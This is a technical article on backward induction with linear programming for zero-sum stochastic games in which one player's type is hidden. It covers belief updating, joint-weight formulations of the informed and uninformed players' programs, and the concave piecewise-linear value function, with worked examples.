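# Backward induction with linear programming for two-player stochastic games in which one player's type is unknown

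## The game, its equilibria and the problem that beliefs create

A stochastic game is played in stages. At each stage the game is in some state, and the players simultaneously choose actions and receive payoffs that depend on the state and the actions. The game then moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the actions. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the model for two players with opposed interests. Each player in Shapley's game knows everything except the opponent's next move. In the 1960s Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied a different case, in which two players repeatedly face the same table of payoffs but only one of them knows which table it is.

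Real conflicts can combine a hidden type with a visible state that changes during play. Li and Shamma (2017), in *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games*, mention an attacker who jams a wireless sensor network. The attacker sees which channel the network uses but cannot measure how much traffic gets through, and so never directly learns the payoff of an attack. If the network also has a visible condition that changes during the conflict, such as the number of sensors still running, this is a stochastic game with a hidden type.

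Backward induction is the standard way to solve a game with a last stage. It computes the value of the last stage, adds that value to the payoffs one stage earlier, and repeats this back to the first stage. Each step solves one linear program per state, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. This works when both players know the payoffs. When one player's type is hidden from the other, the value of the later stages depends on how much the other player has learned about it, which depends on earlier strategies that the method has not yet computed.

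### The rules

An informed player and an uninformed player play $N$ stages. The game consists of

- a finite set of public states $s$, with a starting state $s_1$;
- a finite set of types $k$ and a prior $p$, where $p^k>0$ is the probability of type $k$;
- finitely many actions $a$ for the informed player and $b$ for the uninformed player;
- a payoff $M_s^k(a,b)$ for each state, type and pair of actions, which the uninformed player pays to the informed player;
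- transition odds $q(s'\mid s,a,b)$, the probability that the next public state is $s'$.

Chance draws the informed player's type once, before the first stage, and only that player learns it. At each stage both players see the public state, choose actions simultaneously, and then see both actions. Both remember everything they have seen, and both know the prior, the payoff tables and the transition probabilities. The game is zero-sum, so the informed player wants the total of the $N$ payments to be large and the uninformed player wants it to be small.

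The uninformed player does not see the payments during play. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, explain that a player who saw both the actions and the payment could quickly infer the payoff table. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, make the same assumption for a game with many players, who learn their rewards only at the end. The type does not appear in $q$ either, so the uninformed player learns nothing about the type from a change in the public state beyond what the actions have already revealed.

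With a single public state, this is the repeated game of Li and Shamma. The type is drawn at random once and then stays fixed, whereas in some related models the hidden information changes during play. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025) describes a game in which the hidden state follows a Markov chain (a random process whose next state depends only on the current one) and the informed player learns the new state at every stage. In *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2017), the informed player's actions also influence the hidden state.

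### Strategies, beliefs and equilibrium

The public history at stage $t$ is $h_t=(s_1,a_1,b_1,\dots,s_t)$. A behaviour strategy $\tau$ for the uninformed player gives a probability for each action $b$ after every public history. A behaviour strategy $\sigma$ for the informed player does the same for each action $a$, but its probabilities can also depend on the player's type. A player could instead choose a complete plan at random before the game and then follow it. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) recalls Kuhn's theorem, by which both ways of randomising produce the same probabilities over courses of play, so we can consider only behaviour strategies.

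Two strategies produce an expected total

$$\gamma(\sigma,\tau)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{N}M^k_{s_t}(a_t,b_t)\Big],$$

where the expectation runs over the type as well as over the actions and the states. Against the most damaging reply, $\sigma$ earns $\min_\tau\gamma(\sigma,\tau)$. The most that the informed player can guarantee is therefore $\max_\sigma\min_\tau\gamma(\sigma,\tau)$, and the least to which the uninformed player can hold the total is $\min_\tau\max_\sigma\gamma(\sigma,\tau)$. Everything in the game is finite, so the two numbers are equal by the minimax theorem. Their common amount is the value of the game. A strategy that guarantees it is a security strategy.

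A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. A pair of security strategies, one for each player, always forms a Nash equilibrium. The first guarantees at least the value and the second concedes at most the value, so together they produce exactly the value, and neither player can do better against the other's strategy. The value is an average over types, but when the informed player replies to a given $\tau$, it cannot raise that average by doing worse for one type to do better for another. Each type has its own part of $\sigma$ and a positive prior probability, so a best reply must be best for every type separately.

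The belief at a public history is the probability of each type given that history and the informed player's strategy. It starts at the prior. Suppose it stands at $p$ when a stage begins, and type $k$ plays $a$ with probability $x^k(a)$. Once the uninformed player has seen $a$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$\pi^k(p,x,a)=\frac{p^k x^k(a)}{\bar x(a)},\qquad \bar x(a)=\sum_j p^j x^j(a).$$

The denominator is the overall probability of $a$. Gilpin and Sandholm give an example with two equally likely types, one of which plays an action U with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. After U, the probability of the first type is $0.375/(0.375+0.125)=3/4$. If both types played U equally often, seeing U would leave that probability at 1/2. Updating on an action therefore requires knowing how likely every type was to play it, including the types that chance did not draw. If no type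 ever plays $a$, the denominator is zero and the rule is undefined.

Nash equilibrium requires each strategy to be optimal only from the start of the game. If play reaches a public state only after a mistake by the uninformed player, the informed player's strategy can prescribe a bad action there and still be part of a Nash equilibrium. Equilibrium play never reaches that state, so the bad action does not lower the informed player's expected payoff. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, raise this objection and adopt perfect Bayesian equilibrium instead. It consists of a strategy for each player and a belief for every public history. Each strategy must be optimal from every history onwards, given the beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

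### A matrix game as a linear program

Take away the stages and the types, and a matrix game remains: one table $M(a,b)$ and one simultaneous choice. If the row player, who receives the payoffs, plays $a$ with probability $x(a)$, then column $b$ yields $\sum_a x(a)M(a,b)$. When every column yields at least $v$, so does every mixture of columns, since a mixture yields a weighted average. The row player's best guarantee is therefore the solution of

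$$\max_{x,v}\; v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x(a)M(a,b)\ge v\ \text{ for every } b,\qquad \sum_a x(a)=1,\quad x(a)\ge 0.$$

Each of the opponent's actions gives one inequality, which is linear in the unknowns $x(a)$ and $v$. For a payoff table with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the constraints are $3x\ge v$ and $1-x\ge v$, where $x$ is the probability of the first row. The largest possible $v$ is $3/4$, reached at $x=1/4$, where $3x=1-x$.

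Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose optimum is the tightest bound on the optimum of the first. Here it is easy to derive. Give the inequality for column $b$ a weight $y(b)\ge 0$, let the weights sum to one, and add the inequalities up:

$$v\;\le\;\sum_b y(b)\sum_a x(a)M(a,b)\;\le\;\max_a\sum_b M(a,b)\,y(b).$$

The right-hand side does not contain $x$, so any choice of weights puts a ceiling on what the row player can guarantee. The lowest ceiling solves

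$$\min_{y,w}\; w\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_b M(a,b)\,y(b)\le w\ \text{ for every } a,\qquad \sum_b y(b)=1,\quad y(b)\ge 0.$$

This is the column player's own problem, with $y$ as its strategy. Its inequalities are best-response constraints, which require that no row earn more than $w$. The two optima are equal by the strong duality theorem of linear programming, and Gilpin and Sandholm point out that the minimax theorem for matrix games follows from it. A solver that has found $x$ normally returns $y$ as well, as the multipliers on the column inequalities. In the small table, $y$ puts probability 1/4 on the first column, and both rows then earn 3/4.

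### Working back when nothing is hidden

Now bring back the stages and the public states, but let both players know the payoffs $M_s(a,b)$. Write $V_n(s)$ for the value of the game from state $s$ with $n$ stages to go, and set $V_0(s)=0$. Shapley's recursion is

$$V_n(s)=\operatorname{val}\Big[M_s(a,b)+\sum_{s'}q(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{n-1}(s')\Big],$$

where "val" stands for the value of the matrix game with these entries. Sorin, in *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, describes the step as playing the game once and adding to the payoff the worth of the new state. The added sum is the continuation value. By the time the calculation reaches stage $n$ from the end, every $V_{n-1}(s')$ is a known number, so the bracket is an ordinary payoff table and the linear program for matrix games applies to it unchanged. The whole game takes one program per state per stage.

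Raghavan's *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games* gives an example with two states. In state 1 the players face the table with 3 and 1 on the diagonal. A diagonal outcome keeps them in state 1, and any other outcome sends them to state 2, where all payoffs are zero from then on. Raghavan gives each stage half the weight of the one before, but the values here are for plain totals. With one stage to go, $V_1(1)=3/4$. With two stages to go, the diagonal entries become $3\tfrac34$ and $1\tfrac34$, the row player should choose the first row with probability 7/22, and $V_2(1)=105/88$, about 1.19. With three stages to go, the value is about 1.44. The value of staying in state 1 adds the same amount to both diagonal entries, which brings their ratio closer to 1 and the optimal mixture closer to even odds.

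Renault proves the recursion in a few lines. Let $v$ be the value of the enlarged table at $s$. The maximising player can guarantee a total of at least $v$ by playing an optimal mixture for that table now and an optimal strategy for the shorter game from whatever state comes next. The minimising player can likewise keep the total to at most $v$. Hence $V_n(s)=v$. The resulting strategies are Markov, meaning they depend only on the current state and the stage.

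Having a last stage helps because, if the data are rational, every step of the computation then gives rational numbers. Shapley's original game had no last stage, only a positive chance of stopping after each stage, which amounts to discounting. In the discounted version of Raghavan's example, the value is the irrational number $(-4+2\sqrt{13})/3$. No single linear program with rational data can compute this value, since any such program with a finite optimum has a rational optimal value.

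### Two types at even odds

The smallest game that shows the effect of a hidden type has one public state, two actions per player and two equally likely types. Gilpin and Sandholm credit it to Aumann and Maschler. The informed player chooses the row and the uninformed player the column.

| | Type A, column L | Type A, column R | Type B, column L | Type B, column R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row U | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
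| Row D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If both players knew the type, the uninformed player would never lose anything, because R is safe against type A and L is safe against type B. If neither knew it, they would face the average table, with 1/2 at (U,L) and (D,R), and the value would be 1/4 per stage.

With one stage to play, the informed player should use the secret, choosing U as type A and D as type B. The uninformed player then loses 1/2 on average with either column, twice the value of the average table. More generally, let $p$ now be the probability of type A alone. The uninformed player loses at most $p$ on average by choosing L and at most $1-p$ by choosing R. The same revealing play attains both bounds, so the value of a single stage is $\min(p,1-p)$.

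Revealing the type this way hurts the informed player over many stages. An opponent who keeps seeing U concludes that the type is A and switches to R, after which the informed player earns nothing. Gilpin and Sandholm report that in the infinitely repeated game, the informed player does best to ignore the type and earn 1/4 per stage, the value of the average table.

That does not hold in general, so the right amount to reveal has to be computed. If the two 1s in the table are changed to −1s, the informed player can get the ideal payoff of 0 at every stage by playing D as type A and U as type B, even though this reveals the type. Gilpin and Sandholm take a third game, with three columns, from Shmuel Zamir. In it, the informed player earns 0 by either hiding or revealing everything, but earns 1 per stage by choosing U with probability 0.75 as one type and 0.25 as the other, then sticking to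 the chosen row.

### Why the recursion does not carry over

Suppose the two-type example has two stages. The last stage has value $\min(p,1-p)$, where $p$ is the belief in type A after the first stage. Shapley's recursion requires this value to be a constant in the first-stage table. To find it, suppose that in the first stage type A plays U with probability $u$ and type B plays D with probability $u$. By Bayes' rule, the belief in type A is then $u$ after U and $1-u$ after D.

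| $u$ | Expected payoff, first stage | Belief in A after U | Belief in A after D | Worth of last stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

When one player's type is unknown, the continuation value changes with that player's strategy, so the linear program can't treat it as a constant. If the type were known, the value would depend on the actions the players took. Here it also depends on the probability with which each type would have taken those actions, and these probabilities are the linear program's unknowns.

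Guessing the beliefs, solving for the strategy, correcting the beliefs and repeating never converges in this example. Suppose the uninformed player mixes evenly in the first stage, and again in the last stage whenever the belief is even. If the first guess is that the belief stays even, each type expects 1/2 from the last stage whatever it does now, so type A plays U and type B plays D. The corrected beliefs are then that U reveals A and D reveals B, and the uninformed player answers U with R and D with L. Against those answers, type A prefers to open with D. It gives up an expected 1/2 in the first stage but gets 1 in the last, because the uninformed player takes it for type B and plays L. Type B opens with U for the same reason. After the next correction, U indicates B and the uninformed player answers it with L. Type A then returns to U and type B to D, and the cycle repeats.

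The strategy depends on the continuation value, which depends on the belief, which depends on the strategy. Ouyang and colleagues call this the "circular dependence between strategies and beliefs" and trace it to signalling, the leakage of private information through actions. They find no signalling when a player's private information stops affecting anyone's payoff after the current stage, so one can compute all the beliefs first and then the strategies by ordinary backward induction. Li, Langbort and Shamma (2017), in *An LP approach for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Repeated Bayesian Games*, use the same distinction to classify the earlier literature. This method does not work when a type lasts the whole game and affects every payoff. For general games with private types, Vasal and colleagues describe the search for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium as one fixed-point problem over the strategies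 and beliefs at all stages, on a set of histories that grows exponentially. The two-type example has $4^{t-1}$ public histories at stage $t$, or 262,144 at stage ten.

The zero-sum game with a single informed player is kinder than that, because it has a value at every belief. Li and Shamma give a recursion for this value in the repeated game. With the public state written in, it becomes

$$V_n(s,p)=\max_x\min_y\Big[\sum_{k,a,b}p^k x^k(a)\,y(b)\,M^k_s(a,b)+\sum_{a,b,s'}\bar x(a)\,y(b)\,q(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{n-1}\big(s',\pi(p,x,a)\big)\Big].$$

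The informed player chooses $x$ knowing that the belief will follow from it by Bayes' rule, so wrong guesses cannot arise. The recursion is correct, but it is not yet a linear program. The continuation value is now a function of a belief that can take a continuum of values, rather than one number per state. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) describes approximation as often necessary for this reason in dynamic games with private types in general. The unknown $x$ also appears in two places, as the factor $\bar x(a)$ in front of the continuation value and inside $\pi$, where Bayes' rule divides by that same factor. The second sum vanishes only at the last stage, because no later play remains for the belief to influence.

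## Solving the last stage: a linear program with types

At the last stage, only the first sum in the recursion for $V_n(s,p)$ remains. The players make a single simultaneous choice, and one of them knows the type. Both know the public state $s$, so we can omit it and write the payoffs as $M^k(a,b)$. The belief at the start of the stage is $p$, which is the prior if the game has only one stage.

### The informed player's program

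If type $k$ plays $a$ with probability $x^k(a)$, the uninformed player's expected loss from action $b$ is $\sum_{k,a}p^kx^k(a)M^k(a,b)$. As in a matrix game, the informed player wants to make the smallest of these losses as large as possible, and therefore maximises a number $v$ that is no greater than any of them.

For a single known $p$, this is already a linear program, because the $p^k$ are constants. It stops being one when the stage belongs to a longer game. The belief then depends on the informed player's earlier strategy, so $p^k$ is an unknown as well, and $p^kx^k(a)$ is a product of two unknowns. Ponssard and Sorin, in *The LP Formulation of Finite Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information*, replace the product with a single variable, the joint weight

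$$Z(a,k)=p^k x^k(a).$$

This is the probability that the type is $k$ and the informed player plays $a$. The program becomes

$$\max_{Z,v}\; v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{k,a}M^k(a,b)\,Z(a,k)\ge v\ \text{ for every } b,\qquad \sum_a Z(a,k)=p^k\ \text{ for every } k,\qquad Z(a,k)\ge 0.$$

The equality constraints hold because type $k$ must play some action, so its weights add up to its own probability. Every strategy gives a table of weights that satisfies the constraints, and every such table gives back a strategy through $x^k(a)=Z(a,k)/p^k$, except that the division fails when $p^k=0$. A type with probability zero adds nothing to the average payoff, so any mixture will do for it at this stage. The formula in *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* returns a row of zeros in this case, which is not a probability distribution, so an implementation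 should replace that row with some mixture.

The weights can be arranged in a table with one row per action and one column per type. Dividing a column by its sum gives that type's strategy, and dividing a row by its sum gives the belief after that action, since the row sum is $\bar x(a)$, the denominator in Bayes' rule. The weights therefore describe both the strategy and the beliefs, and the linear program contains no division.

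The belief now appears only on the right-hand side of the equality constraints. Multiplying every weight $p^k$ by the same positive number multiplies the optimal $v$ by that number, so the program still makes sense when the weights add up to less than one. The recursion over stages uses this scaling property.

### The uninformed player's program

The dual comes from the same step as in the matrix game, a sum of the column inequalities with weights $y(b)\ge0$ that add up to one:

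$$v\;\le\;\sum_b y(b)\sum_{k,a}M^k(a,b)\,Z(a,k)\;=\;\sum_{k,a}Z(a,k)\Big[\sum_b M^k(a,b)\,y(b)\Big].$$

The bracket is what type $k$ expects from action $a$ when the uninformed player mixes according to $y$. Now choose for each type a number $w^k$ that is at least as large as the bracket for every $a$. The joint weights of type $k$ are non-negative and add up to $p^k$, so the right-hand side is at most $\sum_k p^kw^k$. The lowest ceiling of this kind solves

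$$\min_{y,w}\;\sum_k p^k w^k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_b M^k(a,b)\,y(b)\le w^k\ \text{ for every } a \text{ and } k,\qquad \sum_b y(b)=1,\quad y(b)\ge 0.$$

Both programs have feasible solutions. Spreading each $p^k$ evenly over the actions and taking $v$ low enough gives one for the first program, and taking any mixture and setting the $w^k$ high enough gives one for the second. By strong duality, the two programs have the same optimal value, which is $V_1(p)$.

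The second program is the uninformed player's problem. Against a fixed $y$, type $k$ can earn at most its largest bracketed term, which is also the smallest $w^k$ that the constraints allow. The objective is therefore the average loss when every type plays its best reply, and the uninformed player picks the mixture that minimizes this loss. There is one best-response constraint for each pair of an action and a type. Each type has its own $w^k$, instead of the single $w$ in the matrix game, because the uninformed player uses one mixture against several possible opponents, each with its own best reply.

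The numbers $w^k$ are the payoff bounds. Like the belief, they form a list with one entry per type, but they are payoffs rather than probabilities, so they can be negative or larger than one and need not add up to any fixed total. If all of type $k$'s payoffs rise by 5, then $w^k$ rises by 5 and the optimal $y$ stays the same. *Security Strategies of Both Players* works with the negatives of these numbers and calls them regret. If a type has probability zero, its bound has no effect on the objective, so a solver may return a needlessly large one. The true bound is the largest bracket for that type.

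As in the matrix game, one run of a solver gives the informed player's solution, $y$, and the payoff bounds, which are the multipliers on the equalities $\sum_aZ(a,k)=p^k$. At the optimum, every inequality in the derivation above holds with equality. Hence $Z(a,k)$ is positive only if action $a$ gives type $k$ a payoff equal to its bound, and $y(b)$ is positive only if the uninformed player's loss from column $b$ is exactly $v$. Each type and the uninformed player therefore play only best replies, so the two solutions form an equilibrium of the last stage.

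### Origin and size

*A Note on the L-P Formulation of Zero-Sum Sequential Games* (Ponssard, 1974) gives an earlier form of these programs for a game in which the informed player moves first and the uninformed player sees the move before replying. The uninformed player therefore needs a separate mixture of replies for each move, and the informed player maximises a sum of guarantees, one per move, instead of a single $v$.

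Ponssard was mainly interested in the size of the linear program. The older way to turn such a game into a linear program listed every complete plan of each player in one payoff table. With $K$ types, $I$ moves for the informed player and $J$ replies, that table has $I^K$ rows and $J^I$ columns, while the matrix in Ponssard's program measures $KI+I$ by $K+IJ$. For ten types and five actions on each side, the table has about 9.8 million rows and 3,125 columns, compared with 55 rows and 35 columns for Ponssard's matrix.

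The note also uses the conditions that link the two optimal solutions to show that the uninformed player gains nothing from learning the informed player's optimal strategy. Suppose the uninformed player knew that strategy, used Bayes' rule to compute the belief after each move, and then chose the reply that minimizes its cost. For every move that occurs with positive probability, the resulting cost would equal the average of the payoff bounds at that belief, which the strategy computed without any belief already achieves.

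Ponssard and Sorin's 1980 formulation covers simultaneous moves and allows both players to have private types. It also applies to any finite game that follows the chance move, if the "actions" are complete plans for that game. The programs above are the special case in which the second player has only one type, and Li and Shamma's $N$-stage programs reduce to them when $N=1$. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) uses a pair of linear programs of the same kind for a defender who knows the type of the game and an attacker who does not. The attacker's program minimises a prior-weighted sum of one number per type, and its strategy variables describe only the attacker's own actions.

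### The value as a function of the belief

Backward induction requires the value of the last stage, $V_1(p)$, at every belief $p$ that earlier play could produce. The constraints of the uninformed player's program do not contain $p$, so each feasible pair of a mixture and a list of bounds gives an objective value $\sum_kp^kw^k$ that is linear in $p$. $V_1(p)$ is the smallest of these values. A minimum of linear functions is concave, meaning that it never falls below the straight line between two points on its graph.

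It is also piecewise linear. A linear program of this form has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible set. The set has finitely many corners, and they stay in the same place whatever $p$ is. If $w_1,\dots,w_m$ are the lists of bounds at the corners, then

$$V_1(p)=\min_{i=1,\dots,m}\;\sum_k p^k w_i^k.$$

Each linear piece of the value is thus given by a list of payoff bounds, which are the coefficients of the belief on that piece.

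Ponssard and Sorin prove concavity from the informed player's side. If one table of weights is feasible at the belief $p'$ and another at $p''$, their average is feasible at the average belief and guarantees the average of the amounts they guarantee. Sorin and Zamir (2015), in *Full Information on One Side*, state concavity for any one-shot game of this kind with convex strategy sets and bounded payoffs that are linear in each player's strategy. Concavity therefore does not require finitely many actions, although piecewise linearity does require a finite game.

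Concavity also implies that the informed player never gains from a public signal about the type. Suppose that, before the players choose, such a signal moves the belief from $p$ to $p_i$ with probability $\lambda_i$. The average value afterwards, $\sum_i \lambda_i V_1(p_i)$, is at most $V_1(p)$. This is because the informed player can privately run a lottery that produces the same beliefs, then play the strategy that is optimal for the drawn belief. By the splitting lemma in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018), a lottery whose odds depend on the type can produce any set of beliefs that averages to $p$. To reach belief $p_i$ with probability $\lambda_i$, type $k$ draws signal $i$ with probability $\lambda_ip_i^k/p^k$. The informed player then gets at least the average value under the public signal, since an opponent who does not see the draw cannot do better than one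 who does.

A game taken from Ponssard and Sorin's own example shows the pieces and the bounds together. The informed player is weak with probability $p$ and strong otherwise, and can pass or bet. (The names are added here for convenience.)

| | Weak, column L | Weak, column R | Strong, column L | Strong, column R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Let $y$ be the probability that the uninformed player chooses L. The weak type can earn the larger of 0 and $2y-1$, and the strong type can earn $2-y$. When $p$ is below 1/3, the best choice is $y=1$, the bounds are 1 for both types, and the value is 1. When $p$ is above 1/3, the best choice is $y=1/2$, the bounds are 0 for the weak type and 3/2 for the strong type, and the value is $3(1-p)/2$. The value is piecewise linear in $p$, and Ponssard and Sorin point out that finitely many values determine such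 a function. Here the values 1, 1 and 0 at $p=0$, $1/3$ and $1$ determine the whole graph.

At even odds, the strong type always bets and the weak type bets half the time. The joint weights on a bet are 1/2 and 1/4, so the belief in the weak type after a bet is 1/3, which is where the pieces meet. At every $p$ above 1/3, the weak type bluffs just often enough to keep the belief after a bet at 1/3. The uninformed player would strictly prefer R if the weak type bluffed more, and L if it bluffed less.

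The uninformed player's strategy bounds each type's payoff even if the prior is wrong. An even mixture, for example, holds the weak type to 0 and the strong type to 3/2. If the true probability of the weak type were 0.2, this mixture would hold the expected payoff to at most 1.2, compared with the value of 1 that the right mixture achieves. In general, a list of bounds that is optimal at one belief gives a straight line (with more types, a plane) that touches the value function at that belief and lies on or above it everywhere else. Ponssard and Sorin (1982), in *Optimal Behavioral Strategies in 0-Sum Games with Almost Perfect Information*, call such a plane a supporting hyperplane and interpret it as a vector of payoffs, one per type, that the uninformed player should secure over the rest of the game. The uninformed player needs the prior only to choose the list, and can then work from the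 bounds alone.

### The two-type example at its last stage

In the two-type example, let $p$ be the probability of type A. Only two joint weights earn anything, $Z(U,A)$ against L and $Z(D,B)$ against R, so the informed player's program is

$$\max\; v\quad\text{subject to}\quad Z(U,A)\ge v,\qquad Z(D,B)\ge v,$$

together with the constraints that the weights of type A sum to $p$ and those of type B to $1-p$. The first weight can be at most $p$ and the second at most $1-p$. The program therefore confirms the value found earlier, $V_1(p)=\min(p,1-p)$, with $V_1(1/2)=1/2$.

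For the uninformed player, let $y$ again be the probability of L. Type A can earn $y$ by playing U and type B can earn $1-y$ by playing D, so the smallest possible bounds are $w^A=y$ and $w^B=1-y$. The cost is

$$p\,y+(1-p)(1-y)=(1-p)+(2p-1)\,y.$$

This falls in $y$ when A is the less likely type and rises in $y$ when A is the more likely one. The two corners of the program are $y=1$, with bounds $(1,0)$, and $y=0$, with bounds $(0,1)$. They give the linear pieces $p$ and $1-p$.

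| Belief in A | Value | Probability of L | Bounds for A and B | Informed player's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 and 0 | A plays U; B plays D with probability at least 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | any $y$ | $y$ and $1-y$ | A plays U; B plays D |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 and 1 | B plays D; A plays U with probability at least 1/3 |

If one type is more likely than the other, it has some freedom, because it only needs to put enough probability on its rewarding action to match the other type. The informed player loses this freedom when the types are equally likely and must reveal the type completely.

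Letting the informed player use the type also makes the value piecewise linear. If the informed player ignored it and played the same mixture as A and as B, the value would be that of the average table, which Renault gives as $p(1-p)$, a curve with no straight pieces. The joint weights would then have to satisfy $Z(a,k)=p^kx(a)$ with one common $x$, which puts the belief back among the coefficients of the program. Ponssard and Sorin note that the value is piecewise linear for every finite number of stages. But $p(1-p)$ is also the long-run average value of this game when the stages never end, so piecewise linearity can disappear in the limit.

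At $p=1/2$ the coefficient of $y$ in the uninformed player's cost is zero, so every mixture is optimal. A solver will return only one of them, often a corner such as $y=1$. Every mixture has an expected cost of 1/2, but each type's payoff depends on the mixture. With $y=1$, type A gets 1 and type B gets 0, while an even mixture gives each type 1/2. In a single-stage game, the uninformed player has no reason to prefer one mixture to another. But if there is an earlier stage, each type considers its own expected payoff from the last stage when choosing its first action, and some mixtures then give a type a reason to deviate.

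## Working backwards for the informed player

The informed player can choose its first action without knowing which of those mixtures the uninformed player will use at the last stage. It needs only the value of the last stage at each belief, because it can guarantee that amount against every mixture. The same holds at every earlier stage, so the informed player can work backwards using only the values.

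### Why the recursion holds

In the recursion, $V_n(s,p)$ is the most that any stage strategy $x$ can guarantee, counting this stage's expected payoff plus the expected value of $V_{n-1}$ at the next state and the updated belief. For the first half of the proof, suppose the informed player uses the best $x$ now and then, after action $a$ and new state $s'$, plays an optimal strategy for the shorter game at the belief $\pi(p,x,a)$. Whatever the uninformed player does, the total is at least the amount in the recursion.

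For the other half, let $x$ be the first stage of any strategy of the informed player. An opponent who knew this strategy could choose the most damaging reply to $x$, work out the belief after each action, and then hold the later payments to at most $V_{n-1}$ at that belief. So no strategy can guarantee more than the value given by the recursion. The uninformed player does not know the strategy, but a guarantee must hold against every opponent, including one who plays these replies by chance.

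Renault, in *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information*, proves the recursion for a hidden state that follows a Markov chain, with values written as averages per stage. Renault also shows that the informed player can ignore the opponent's past actions, which carry no information about the hidden state. Chen, Guo and Liao (2021), in *Discounted semi-Markov games with incomplete information on one side*, study a game closer to this one, in which chance fixes the type at the start and both players' actions move a public state. Stages last for random lengths of time and the game never ends, but discounting keeps the total payoff finite. They obtain a similar equation for the value and an iterative algorithm for each player.

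### Removing the division from Bayes' rule

The obstacle in the recursion was the term $\bar x(a)\,V_{n-1}(s',\pi(p,x,a))$. To compute it from the table of joint weights, we divide row $a$ by its sum to get the belief, evaluate $V_{n-1}(s',\cdot)$ at that belief, and multiply the result by the same sum.

The two operations cancel. If $w_1,\dots,w_m$ are the lists of payoff bounds for the shorter game in state $s'$, then $V_{n-1}(s',p)=\min_i\sum_k p^kw_i^k$. Like the value of the last stage, this formula scales with the weights. Hence

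$$\bar x(a)\,V_{n-1}\big(s',\pi(p,x,a)\big)=V_{n-1}\big(s',Z(a,\cdot)\big)=\min_i\sum_k w_i^k\,Z(a,k).$$

In the two-type example, suppose the weights on U are 0.3 for type A and 0.1 for type B. Then U has probability 0.4, and the belief in A after U is 3/4. The last stage is worth 1/4 at that belief, so the term equals $0.4\times\tfrac14=0.1$. Taking the smaller of the two weights gives the same result without computing the belief. When no type plays $a$, the belief after $a$ is undefined, but the row contains only zeros, so the term is zero and the value is unaffected.

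Li and Shamma use this identity to turn their recursion into a linear program. With it, the recursion becomes

$$V_n(s,p)=\max_Z\min_b\Big[\sum_{k,a}M^k_s(a,b)\,Z(a,k)+\sum_{a,s'}q(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{n-1}\big(s',Z(a,\cdot)\big)\Big],$$

where the weights of each type $k$ add up to $p^k$. The minimum now runs over single actions $b$, as in a matrix game.

### The stage program

One nonlinear object is left, the minimum over $i$ inside $V_{n-1}$. To remove it, introduce a continuation variable $c(a,s')$ for each action $a$ and each possible next state $s'$, and solve

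$$\begin{aligned}\max_{Z,c,v}\quad & v\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{k,a}M^k_s(a,b)\,Z(a,k)+\sum_{a,s'}q(s'\mid s,a,b)\,c(a,s')\ \ge\ v && \text{for every } b,\\ & c(a,s')\ \le\ \sum_k w_i^k(s')\,Z(a,k) && \text{for every } a,\ s' \text{ and } i,\\ & \sum_a Z(a,k)=p^k \ \text{ for every } k,\qquad Z(a,k)\ge 0.\end{aligned}$$

The first line of constraints has one inequality per action of the uninformed player, as at the last stage, but each now includes the value of the rest of the game. The second line bounds each continuation variable above by every linear piece of the next stage's value. The numbers $w_i^k(s')$ come from the previous step of the calculation, so they are constants here. The variables $c(a,s')$ can be negative, since later payments can go to either player.

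The constraints bound each continuation variable $c(a,s')$ only from above, and the upper bound is the lowest of the linear pieces, which is the true continuation value. The variable enters the first line with a nonnegative coefficient $q(s'\mid s,a,b)$, so raising it never reduces the largest feasible $v$. We can therefore raise every continuation variable to its upper bound without losing optimality. A solver may still leave a variable lower if it affects only columns with slack, so when reporting continuation values, it is safer to recompute them from $Z$ than to read them from the solver's output.

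This works because the value is concave and the informed player maximises. If the value of the last stage were instead $\max(p,1-p)$, the variable $c$ would have to be at most $p$ or at most $1-p$, but not necessarily both. A weight of 1 on either type would allow $c=1$, but the average of these two cases, with weight 1/2 on each type, would allow only $c=1/2$. Linear constraints cannot describe such a set, because they always allow the average of two allowed points.

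When the informed player minimises, all the signs reverse. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) studies an infinite-horizon game of this kind, in which one player sees everything except the opponent's current action. The value of this game is convex. The linear program for a stage uses the joint probability of a state and the informed player's action, along with piecewise linear lower and upper bounds on the value.

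### Finding the pieces for the next step back

The stage program gives the value at one belief, but solving the stage before it requires the value at every belief. As at the last stage, $p$ appears only on the right-hand side of the equality constraints. The feasible set of the dual program therefore does not depend on $p$, so $V_n(s,\cdot)$ is concave and piecewise linear by the same argument as before. The multipliers on the equalities form a new list of payoff bounds, which describes a linear piece of $V_n$ at $p$.

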